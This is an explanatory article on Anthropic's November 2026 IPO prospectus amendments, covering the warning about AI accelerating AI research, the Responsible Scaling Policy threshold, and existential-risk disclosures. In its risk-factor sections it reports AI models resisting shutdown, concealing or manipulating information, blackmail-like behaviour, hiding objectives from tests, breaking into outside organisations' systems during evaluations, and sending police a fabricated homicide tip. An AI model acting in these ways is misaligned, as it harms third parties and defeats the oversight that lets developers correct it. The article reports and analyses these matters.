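# Anthropic's November 2026 IPO Amendment and Its Warning That AI May Soon Speed Up Its Own Development

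## Anthropic's stock market listing and the documents behind it

On 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic filed an amended registration statement, the document US law requires before a company may sell shares to the public. Anthropic added a new risk to those it described for investors, saying that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. Rijo (2026) quoted this warning the next day in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which, like much of the first coverage, was mostly about money.

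Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops AI models and sells access to them. Its main product is Claude, a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce language). People use Claude to answer questions, draft documents and write software. In a June report for the Associated Press, O'Brien (2026) described the company's rise from a little-known research laboratory to a valuation of $965 billion.

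Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. The cover of *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Anthropic's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Seven co-founders and a trust share control of the company under an arrangement that Anthropic calls novel.

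### How a company goes public

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before it, the shares belong to founders, employees and private investors, who cannot easily sell them. Afterwards, anyone with a brokerage account can trade them on an exchange. The company usually issues new shares and keeps the money from selling them, while some existing holders sell a few of their own. Banks called underwriters organise the sale and find investors to buy the shares. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

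A company going public in the United States must first file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale of shares. Most of the form is the prospectus, where the company describes its business, accounts, ownership and risks for potential investors. Until the SEC declares the registration statement "effective", the company may show investors only a preliminary prospectus and may not sell them shares. The covers of Anthropic's preliminary prospectuses carry the standard notice that the information is incomplete and may change.

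The documents also carry a notice that the SEC does not approve the shares or vouch for the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. Telling an investor otherwise is a crime. SEC staff review whether a company has disclosed what the rules require, not whether its forecasts are right. So the warning of 2 November is Anthropic's own statement about itself, and the SEC's later decision to let the sale go ahead is not evidence for it.

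A risk factor is a passage in the prospectus describing something that could make the investment lose value. Companies list many, from lawsuits to the loss of an important customer, and may include a risk because it is severe or because it is likely. Anthropic's list was unusually broad. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that it included the Pentagon, the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan was describing the October version, so the language about existential risk was already in the prospectus a week before the amendment. The amendment added the statement that the company might "imminently" meet its policy's definition.

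A company can revise its registration statement before the SEC declares it effective by filing an amendment, which the SEC labels S-1/A. An amendment can be very long because a company that changes its prospectus commonly files the whole text again, so readers have to compare the two versions to find what is new.

Several rounds of this are normal, and a sentence on the cover allows for them. Under Section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, a registration statement would ordinarily take effect automatically on the twentieth day after filing. Companies therefore state on the cover that they are amending it on whatever dates are necessary to delay that, until the SEC sets an effective date or they file a further amendment that starts the 20-day period. Anthropic included the same wording in every version.

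### From confidential draft to first trade

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which gave it the "option to go public" once the SEC had completed its review. A confidential draft lets a company settle questions of disclosure with SEC staff before competitors and journalists can read the text. The submission set no firm timetable, and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) pointed out that day that Anthropic could still back out.

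The first public document came nearly five months later, on 26 October, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In a short notice the same day, Anthropic (2026) named the Nasdaq Global Select Market as the exchange and ANT as the ticker symbol, but said it had not yet set the number of shares or the price range.

Amendment No. 1 followed one week later, on 2 November. Most of the changes were inside the document. On the cover, the number of shares and the price were still blank, the description of who controls the company was almost word for word the same, and the starting page for the risk factors had moved from 26 to 27.

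Anthropic filed Amendment No. 2 on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), which takes the date from EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings. The amendment filled in the number of shares, 825 million, and their estimated price, $70 to $78 each. Anthropic was selling about 97 percent of the shares, and existing stockholders were selling the rest. The company launched its roadshow the same day (Anthropic, 2026). In a roadshow, a company's managers and underwriters present the offering to large investors.

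Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, kept the share count and the price range. On the cover, Anthropic replaced the statement that it had "applied" to list on Nasdaq with one that it had approval, which shows that the listing process was nearly complete.

The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, and that evening Anthropic (2026) announced a final price of $83, above the top of the range. Trading opened on 19 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Anyone who bought at the offer price therefore had sixteen days to read the new warning.

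### What else the first amendment contained

Rijo explains that a company usually files a first amendment either to answer comments from SEC staff or to update its accounts. Rijo puts this one in the second group, and most of the new material fits, though the amendment also adds text about the safety policy.

The interim accounts in the October prospectus covered the six months to 30 June, in which Anthropic took in $16,286 million and made an operating loss of $693 million. The amendment replaced them with accounts for the nine months to 30 September, adding the third quarter. Some people had accused Anthropic of hiding that quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this unlikely. He argued that 26 days after the end of a quarter was too soon for Anthropic to have full statements ready to the standard required for an S-1, and he expected the results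 and the price in the next amendment. That amendment included the results, and the price range came in the one after it.

Third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, up from $1,382 million a year earlier, and the operating loss was $567 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) compared the quarter with the previous one, and the table combines its figures with Rijo's.

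| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11,555 million | $16,956 million |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The company still made money by its adjusted margin, which excludes stock-based pay and certain charitable charges. Anthropic attributed the operating loss to two main causes. It spent $5.0 billion on compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter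 and the third.

The net loss for the quarter was far bigger, at $23.3 billion. That figure can be misleading because most of the loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become worth more to their holders, and the company records the increase as a loss. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, and that $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment tied to financing agreements. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available on 30 September, counting short-term investments and an unused credit line.

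Anthropic also filled in a total for its future spending, which it had left blank in October. It had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, substantially all for compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next twelve months. The part of this owed to Google's cloud business had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. The spending is also somewhat relevant to the warning, because AI research uses compute whether people or machines do it.

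The interim figures were unaudited, as is usual for such accounts. Anthropic reviewed later events up to 2 November for the notes to the accounts, so the amendment also describes deals from October.

### Recursive self-improvement, existential risk and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. This matters because each round could make the next one faster, with people contributing less and less. Anthropic reserved the term in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company said it was "not there yet" and that the outcome was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

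Anthropic described a series of stages leading to AI agents that build and train models themselves. At first, its staff wrote all their own code. From 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, which are programs that write and edit whole files. By mid-2026 agents were running code on their own and handing hours of work to other agents. Anthropic dated the last stage, when agents build and train the models, "20XX?".

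News reports tend to use the term more loosely. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes it as AI systems building, testing and improving themselves, which could apply to much of what already happens inside AI companies. A company can speed up a great deal by handing more of its research to AI every quarter while people still choose the goals and decide what to build next. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently reach a certain degree of acceleration, not that Claude was about to build its successor unaided.

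An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Such damage includes futures in which people survive but can never recover what they lost, for instance because they have permanently lost control of the world to AI systems. An ordinary catastrophe may kill a great many people but leave the survivors able to rebuild. Recursive self-improvement is relevant because, as Anthropic wrote in June, it might raise the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

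The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) is Anthropic's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and the company can revise it. The policy is deliberately narrow. Anthropic wants it to cover the central measures against the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, and deals with legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents. One part gives recommendations for the whole AI industry, in a table that begins with capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something an AI system can do or bring about that would call for stronger precautions once a developer reaches it. The definition Anthropic cited to its investors, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", comes from this policy.

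## What the amendment says about AI building its successors

Anthropic had warned investors about recursive self-improvement before November. It rewrote one part of that warning twice, in the amendment of 2 November and again on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. In October, Anthropic wrote that it might notice a faster pace of research too late. By 10 November, it was telling investors that it had met a threshold defined in its safety policy. This acceleration threshold is mainly about AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

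| | 26 October | 2 November | 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an acceleration | Anthropic "may not identify" one until afterwards | Anthropic has "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | Same admission |
| Acceleration threshold | No statement that Anthropic was close | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it | Anthropic has "met this threshold" |
| Current models | No statement | Anthropic has designated none as over the threshold | Statement removed |

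### What investors could already read in October

The October prospectus had a risk factor on AI that improves AI. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of the first filing, counts nine risk factors on safety. Six are about AI itself, including recursive self-improvement, weapons development, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour.

Anthropic also told investors that using AI to develop more capable AI could bring serious safety risks, especially if it greatly sped up progress. It said its policy set out how to monitor and reduce those risks as the company came closer to recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes this as background before turning to what was new on 2 November.

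The prospectus presented the same process as a business plan. Mowshowitz, who read the October text closely, concluded that "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, was the core of Anthropic's plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. The risk factor therefore describes what could go wrong with something Anthropic is trying to do, and is not a sign that the company means to avoid AI that improves AI.

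The warning that safeguards might not keep up also dates from October. Ortutay (2026) reported on 27 October, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, that Anthropic thought its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic said this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", any of which could hurt the business.

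The November version gives a more specific cause. According to IT之家's Chinese report, translated back into English here, Anthropic wrote that its growing use of AI systems to speed up its own research might improve model capabilities faster than it could develop, validate and implement matching measures for safety, alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and protection. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), which retells a TechCrunch report, gives nearly the same sentence in English as part of the new disclosure. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement.) Ortutay's summary of the October text does not mention Anthropic's own use of AI as the cause, so Anthropic may have made the sentence more specific in November, but it had already disclosed the risk a week earlier. In both versions, Anthropic wrote only that safeguards could fall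 behind.

### The forecast: "may imminently meet"

The sentence that made the headlines, which Rijo quoted, was about future models. IT之家's translation adds that the forecast was based on the next generation of models rather than existing ones. Anthropic therefore had to predict how capable its next models would be before it could estimate how much they would speed up its research.

"Imminently" suggests weeks or months, but "may" leaves open how likely the event was. Anthropic gave no probability or date, and Hunt noted that the specific evidence behind the forecast was still unclear. Investors had no way to check the forecast, and it would have been hard to show it was wrong even if nothing had happened by the following summer.

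In IT之家's translation, the forecast begins with "for example" and comes straight after the admission that Anthropic has noticed past accelerations late. This is a little odd, because a forecast isn't an example of noticing something late. Anthropic probably meant that measurements of its current models lag behind its research, so it has to rely on estimates for future models.

Some coverage went further than the forecast. IT之家 reported that the filing seemed to warn that Anthropic was about to develop models capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI), and Hunt called the definition an "RSI threshold". Anthropic's policy does treat faster AI-driven progress as a step towards recursive self-improvement, but reaching the threshold would not mean that Claude could build its successor unaided.

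### The admission: "in the past not identified"

In October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until it was over. On 2 November it revised the sentence to say, in IT之家's translation, that it had already failed to spot such an acceleration in time and might fail again. Securities law gives companies a reason to make this kind of change, since describing something as merely possible when it has already happened can mislead investors.

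The change is only a few words long, but it is probably the most informative one in the amendment. In it, Anthropic reports that its development sped up significantly at least once and that it did not realise this until later. The rest of the passage covers what the company expects, has decided or is considering. The admission is also more believable than a boast about fast research, because a company selling shares has little to gain from saying that it misjudged its own rate of progress.

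Anthropic did not say when the acceleration happened, how large it was, how long it went unnoticed or what caused it. AI may not have been the main cause. In its August risk report, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI, though it thought AI had become a key factor in the faster trends since then. It is unclear whether that speed-up is the acceleration Anthropic meant in November.

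The wording of the admission, in both English and Chinese, is about Anthropic's rate of development. IT之家's summary was more alarming. It said that Anthropic had used AI to develop new models, that some of them had made a leap in capability, and that the team had not noticed at the time, which suggests that Anthropic had a model without knowing what it could do. But a company can know how each new model performs and still be slow to see that its models are improving faster than before, because a trend takes several models to show up.

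### The status report: no current model designated

After the forecast, Anthropic wrote, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold," and added that it was still assessing the underlying data. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a short news item from the Chinese site DoNews, reported both statements the next day as part of the new disclosure.

A company can put off designating a model while it looks at the data. So Anthropic was reporting that it had not concluded that any model was over the threshold, a weaker claim than saying that none was. News reports blurred this distinction. Hunt opened by saying that current models "have not crossed it yet" and gave the more careful version further down, while IT之家 wrote that none of Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold.

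On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a review of Anthropic's August report. Zinner relates that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Because opinion was divided, "have not crossed" was a guess, although "we have not designated" was accurate.

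The statement also covered only individual models, but a company can meet the definition through the pace of improvement across all its models. Several models and tools could together double that pace even if none did so alone. And Anthropic had just admitted to missing an earlier acceleration, which makes the lack of a designation a little less reassuring.

### Claude building models on its own

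According to Hunt's report, Anthropic also "does not anticipate being able to safely use Claude" to design and build successive generations of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) fully autonomously and without "meaningful human supervision or understanding", even if this becomes technically possible. Anthropic did not predict when or whether that would happen.

This is a forecast about safety, but the Chinese coverage treated it as a promise. Both IT之家 and 杨 have Anthropic saying that it does not plan to let Claude work this way, and IT之家 adds that the company promised to keep people involved in research for the foreseeable future. Hunt's English is probably closer to the original. Both Chinese versions keep the word "safely", which is odd in a statement that Anthropic has "no plan to safely let" Claude build models but makes sense in one about what the company expects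 to be able to do safely.

Anthropic wrote that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build models alone safely. It did not promise never to do so, and if its safety methods improved enough, it could change its mind without contradicting the prospectus. It also did not say that it would refuse to go ahead if it still thought the practice unsafe. Most readers would assume it would refuse, though, and a company that went ahead after writing this would have a lot to explain to its shareholders and to regulators.

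The sentence also leaves room for a great deal of automation short of full autonomy. Claude could write all the code, propose and run most of the experiments and train the next model, and Anthropic could still say that people were supervising. How much oversight that would involve depends on the word "meaningful", which the company did not define in the wording that Hunt reports. Supervision could mean that a researcher reads and questions each major decision or, in a weaker sense, only that the researcher approves many of them quickly.

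Anthropic mentioned understanding as well as supervision, and people could stop understanding the work they still supervise. Someone can have the authority to stop a training run but no longer understand why the AI designed it that way. Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning, in the filing as it stood on 10 November, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work, to the point where people might find those processes difficult to understand and control.

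### The policy change under consideration

Anthropic wrote that it did not expect full autonomy to be safe, so it was considering updates to its Responsible Scaling Policy that would keep humans in control of its frontier model development. This is a weak statement of intention, because the company could still adopt a lesser version of the updates or drop them. Hunt observed that the filing gave no date for any update.

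Hunt, IT之家 and 杨 all report the aim of keeping humans in control, but none reports a mechanism for doing so. One possible mechanism is a rule requiring a person to approve certain research decisions, such as starting a large training run or giving an AI agent more computing power. Compliance with such a rule would be far easier to check than compliance with a general commitment to human control. The rule would need to specify which decisions count, who approves them and what happens when the AI produces proposals faster than people can read them, and the reported wording covers none of this. The commitment also applies only to Anthropic, so it would not keep people in charge of model development at a competitor.

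Anthropic was considering an update, which suggests that it did not think its policy at the time was enough to guarantee human control. Investors also had a financial reason to care. 杨 pointed out that faster research could lead to new safety constraints, which could affect how quickly Anthropic brings products to market. If the company required more human review, it would lose some of the speed it hopes to gain from AI.

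### How the wording changed again on 10 November

Eight days later, Anthropic replaced the forecast with a decision, writing in Amendment No. 2 that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected of future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on observations of its current models.

The language about the threshold became much stronger, going from "may imminently meet" to "have met", but the evidence may have changed less. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling of the pace that the company expects as well as one it observes, so a company that confidently expects to reach the doubling soon has already met the threshold. The wording could therefore have changed simply because Anthropic became more confident in the same forecast. Zinner reports no new measurement that would explain the change.

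Anthropic also removed the statement that it had not designated any current model. Despite the deletion, the rest of the sentence suggests that it still had not designated one. So does the system card (a developer's report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model at the time. In the card, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner explains, the card and the prospectus can both be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

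The amendment kept the admission about past accelerations and the line about continuing to assess the data. Anthropic added that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow. It was also more direct about the present, writing that its use of AI systems "has already been accelerating our research and development". But it did not say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors reading the prospectus were among the first people to learn of the determination.

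They had eight days to consider it before Anthropic set the final price. Rijo, Hunt, IT之家 and 杨 had all published their accounts by 3 November, so those accounts describe a forecast that Anthropic had replaced before anyone could buy the shares. Zinner's comparison came out on 12 November, five days before Amendment No. 3, and does not establish whether the determination appeared in the final prospectus in the same words.

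## Existential risk and AI misbehaviour among the risk factors

The phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" was already in the October prospectus and an earlier draft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quoted it on 29 September from a version Reuters had reviewed. Anthropic had therefore settled on this warning at least a month before it told investors that it might imminently reach the acceleration threshold.

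### Where the phrase appears

Anthropic's October prospectus says that concerns have been raised "both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if people develop, deploy or operate it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic added that this applied particularly to systems that were "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the warning in full. *AI's exciting investment opportunity* (Carpenter, 2026), a blog post with long extracts from the prospectus, places it on page 46, about twenty pages into the risk factors.

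This claim is narrower than the one in much of the coverage. ABC News said that Anthropic's own models could pose an existential risk. Anthropic's sentence is about advanced AI from any developer, and the danger it describes depends on missing or inadequate safeguards. The company also reports the concern without saying how far it shares it.

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28 percent. Other counts range from about 90 pages to nearly 100. All of these counts cover every kind of risk. Much of the section is about business problems, such as Anthropic's dependence on a few large customers (including SpaceX and Microsoft), local opposition to data centres, and the chance of paying for computing power it doesn't end up needing. Some of it covers political risks, including a court fight over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply-chain risk".

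虎嗅网 counted only nine risk factors on safety, so dangerous AI probably takes up a modest part of the 93 pages, and existential risk very little. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) reports 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the whole document, but many presumably refer to harm to Anthropic's reputation or business.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Anthropic described two main routes to disaster: people could misuse AI, or AI could do harm on its own.

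Anthropic wrote that its most capable models have shown capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects the same of future models. Attackers have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and Anthropic thought misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It also warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states.

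Anthropic wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The possible causes it gave were misalignment, a mistake in specifying the system's objective, and self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown.

In its sentence on existential risk, Anthropic did not specify what it meant by "replicated". A thief could copy a model and run it without safeguards, or a model could copy itself onto computers its developer does not control.

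Several passages explain why Anthropic might not notice a problem in time. In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that models may realise they are being tested, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a good test result is weaker evidence that it is safe. Nolan reports that in the October version Anthropic also warned that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic expected that this might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned its models are.

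On page 28 of the prospectus, in a passage Carpenter quotes, Anthropic also warned that a systemic flaw in current models could spread into later versions and compound there, in ways that might be hard to detect or fix. It added, "These risks will increase as AI systems substantially automate AI research and development," using "will" where companies seldom do in a risk factor. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch misaligned models.

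Some of the broadest warnings are outside the risk factors, in descriptions of the company on pages 7 and 186. Anthropic wrote there that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, and that misaligned systems could "corrupt institutional decision-making" or cause large-scale harm through actions their users cannot see or understand.

Anthropic presented these risks to shareholders as possible financial losses. The company could suffer even if a competitor's model caused a serious incident, because the public and governments might turn against the whole industry. Anthropic also wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry.

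### What Anthropic's own models have done

Most of these warnings are about the future, but some risk factors describe things that have already happened. On page 46, Anthropic wrote that models, "including our own", have shown unexpected strategic or self-preserving behaviour, such as attempts to resist shutdown and to conceal or manipulate information. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) also lists behaviour resembling blackmail.

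According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, the model obtained administrator privileges, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

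Investors who followed the news already knew about some of this. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on its website on 30 July. The models were doing a security exercise with a fictional scenario, in test environments that should have been sealed off from the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs with Irregular, a security company, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic named three models in July and counted four in October, so it had probably found at least one more case by then.

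If Anthropic's account is right, these incidents are mainly evidence of poor containment, because the models were trying to do what their testers had asked and the testers had failed to seal off the environment. That is less alarming than a model deciding for itself to attack someone, but it is still concerning because the models entered the systems of organisations that had not consented, and did not stop.

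On 9 October, seventeen days before the public filing, Anthropic disclosed that on 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model was in an automated test in which it invented tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One of those pages had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website didn't describe a suspect.

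Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, enter personal details or send anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. Still, the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

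Neither Mills nor Ortutay mentions the tip in their accounts of the prospectus, so Anthropic may have disclosed it only on its website. The tip is relevant to the risk factors either way. The intrusions began in April, and Anthropic found them in July. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed them. None of these incidents came close to an existential catastrophe, but in each of them Anthropic was slow to find out what its models had done. According to the sentence on page 46, oversight is one of the things supposed to keep advanced AI from becoming an existential risk.

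### Mowshowitz's criticism of the wording

Mowshowitz thought the warnings were too weak, though most reporters thought them extraordinarily strong. He first concluded from the October prospectus that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment issues as "prosaic", meaning ordinary technical problems. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot".

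He is right that the mention is brief. The sentence on page 46 is about sixty words long, in a 93-page section. Nearly every report quotes this sentence, but it may not be the only mention, since Mowshowitz's own close reading has two headings for people's worries about AI killing everyone.

The passive phrase "Concerns have been raised" leaves open whether Anthropic's leaders believe the concerns are justified, and "within our organization" could refer to a few worried engineers as easily as to the chief executive. Some of the company's senior people have been much plainer elsewhere. Nolan notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to the website The State of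 AI. Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within the decade and said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). An investor who read only the sentence on page 46 would not learn any of this.

The complaint about alignment is less convincing. It does fit some passages, such as Anthropic's statement that AI systems may contain "bugs, errors, or defects" or fail to follow instructions, which could describe any software. But Anthropic also wrote about models that resist shutdown, hide their objectives and recognise tests, and about systems causing large-scale harm that nobody can see. These are among the biggest worries of people concerned about existential risk. It would be fairer to say that Anthropic described alarming behaviour and then discussed it mainly in terms of reputation, regulation and revenue.

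A good reply to Mowshowitz here is that a risk factor is supposed to be about money. Human extinction would wipe out every other investment too, so it gives nobody a financial reason to choose a different company's shares. A smaller disaster that leads governments to restrict Anthropic's models would hurt its shareholders in particular, so it makes sense for the prospectus to spend more space on that.

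The passive voice is also defensible. The company's officers and directors sign the registration statement and can face legal claims over its contents. Anthropic could easily prove that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns. A forecast that its products might well kill everyone would be much harder to support with evidence.

This explains the caution, but I don't think caution required quite so much distance, and Anthropic's later conduct suggests as much.

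On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in the first person that it had "made a determination" about the acceleration threshold, a matter on which informed people disagreed. It could have written as directly that its chief executive and some of its safety researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more. They do hold this view, and investors might have wanted to know that.

### What other companies tell investors

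Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor and IPO expert cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) still called Anthropic's list unusually exhaustive.

The closest comparison is SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to The Straits Times, risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of SpaceX's prospectus, or 14 percent. In the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, they took up roughly 80 of 261 pages, or 31 percent, while the description of the company's business took up only 48. Page counts are a crude measure, because a company can repeat itself for pages or cover a grave risk in one paragraph, and they don't show how SpaceX described the dangers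 of AI.

Some of Anthropic's language about AI is standard. Its warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" uses the same words as Microsoft's annual report for 2018. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in its report for that year that AI could hurt its brands by raising ethical, technological and legal challenges. Both companies were warning about products that might work badly or embarrass them. Anthropic's filing includes such warnings but adds far more serious ones, which may be why Mowshowitz and the reporters had such different impressions of the document.

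The reference to existential risk appears to be new. Mills wrote that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to such extremes, while The Straits Times said that "few, if any" public companies had suggested that their technology could cause human extinction. Neither describes a search through older filings, so the newspaper's more cautious claim is safer. Companies also very rarely tell investors that their own products broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

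OpenAI's prospectus would make a better comparison than SpaceX's, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, mainly develops frontier models. In September its lawyers were still working on the offering documents, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). OpenAI will also have incidents to describe. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during an evaluation.

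## How the acceleration threshold is defined

The published definition of the acceleration threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. This makes it more measurable than Anthropic's sentence on existential risk, which contains nothing investors can measure. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as the earlier pace and how much of the speedup must be due to AI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was in force on 2 November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) still treated it as the latest version four days after the filing. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, and the post gives a personal view. Version 3.4 does not contain the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic apparently paraphrased its policy for investors,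 combining the words "dramatic acceleration" with the condition that automation must be a substantial cause.

### The current definition

The threshold belongs to the part of the policy on automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic is broadly concerned there with AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it assesses only AI research, because AI systems are probably strongest there and progress in other fields is harder to assess. It also reasons that faster AI research could make all the other dangers in the policy develop very quickly.

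Anthropic treats the threshold as met in either of two situations. One is full substitution, in which its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that, according to the system card that Zinner cites. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also at twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without them.
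- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra compute or general gains in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

"Extended" means lasting at least three model generations, so one unusually good release does not set the baseline. The expected rate is harder to determine because it estimates how fast Anthropic would progress if its researchers had no serious help from AI, which nobody can observe. Neither baseline has fixed dates. Anthropic used to measure against the years 2018 to 2024 but dropped those dates in April 2026, so descriptions of the threshold that still use them are out of date.

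"Twice the rate" means making two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which compute triples and algorithms get three times as much out of the same compute, which together make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years would give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), so a year at twice the rate would also be 81-fold, rather than 18-fold (2 × 9).

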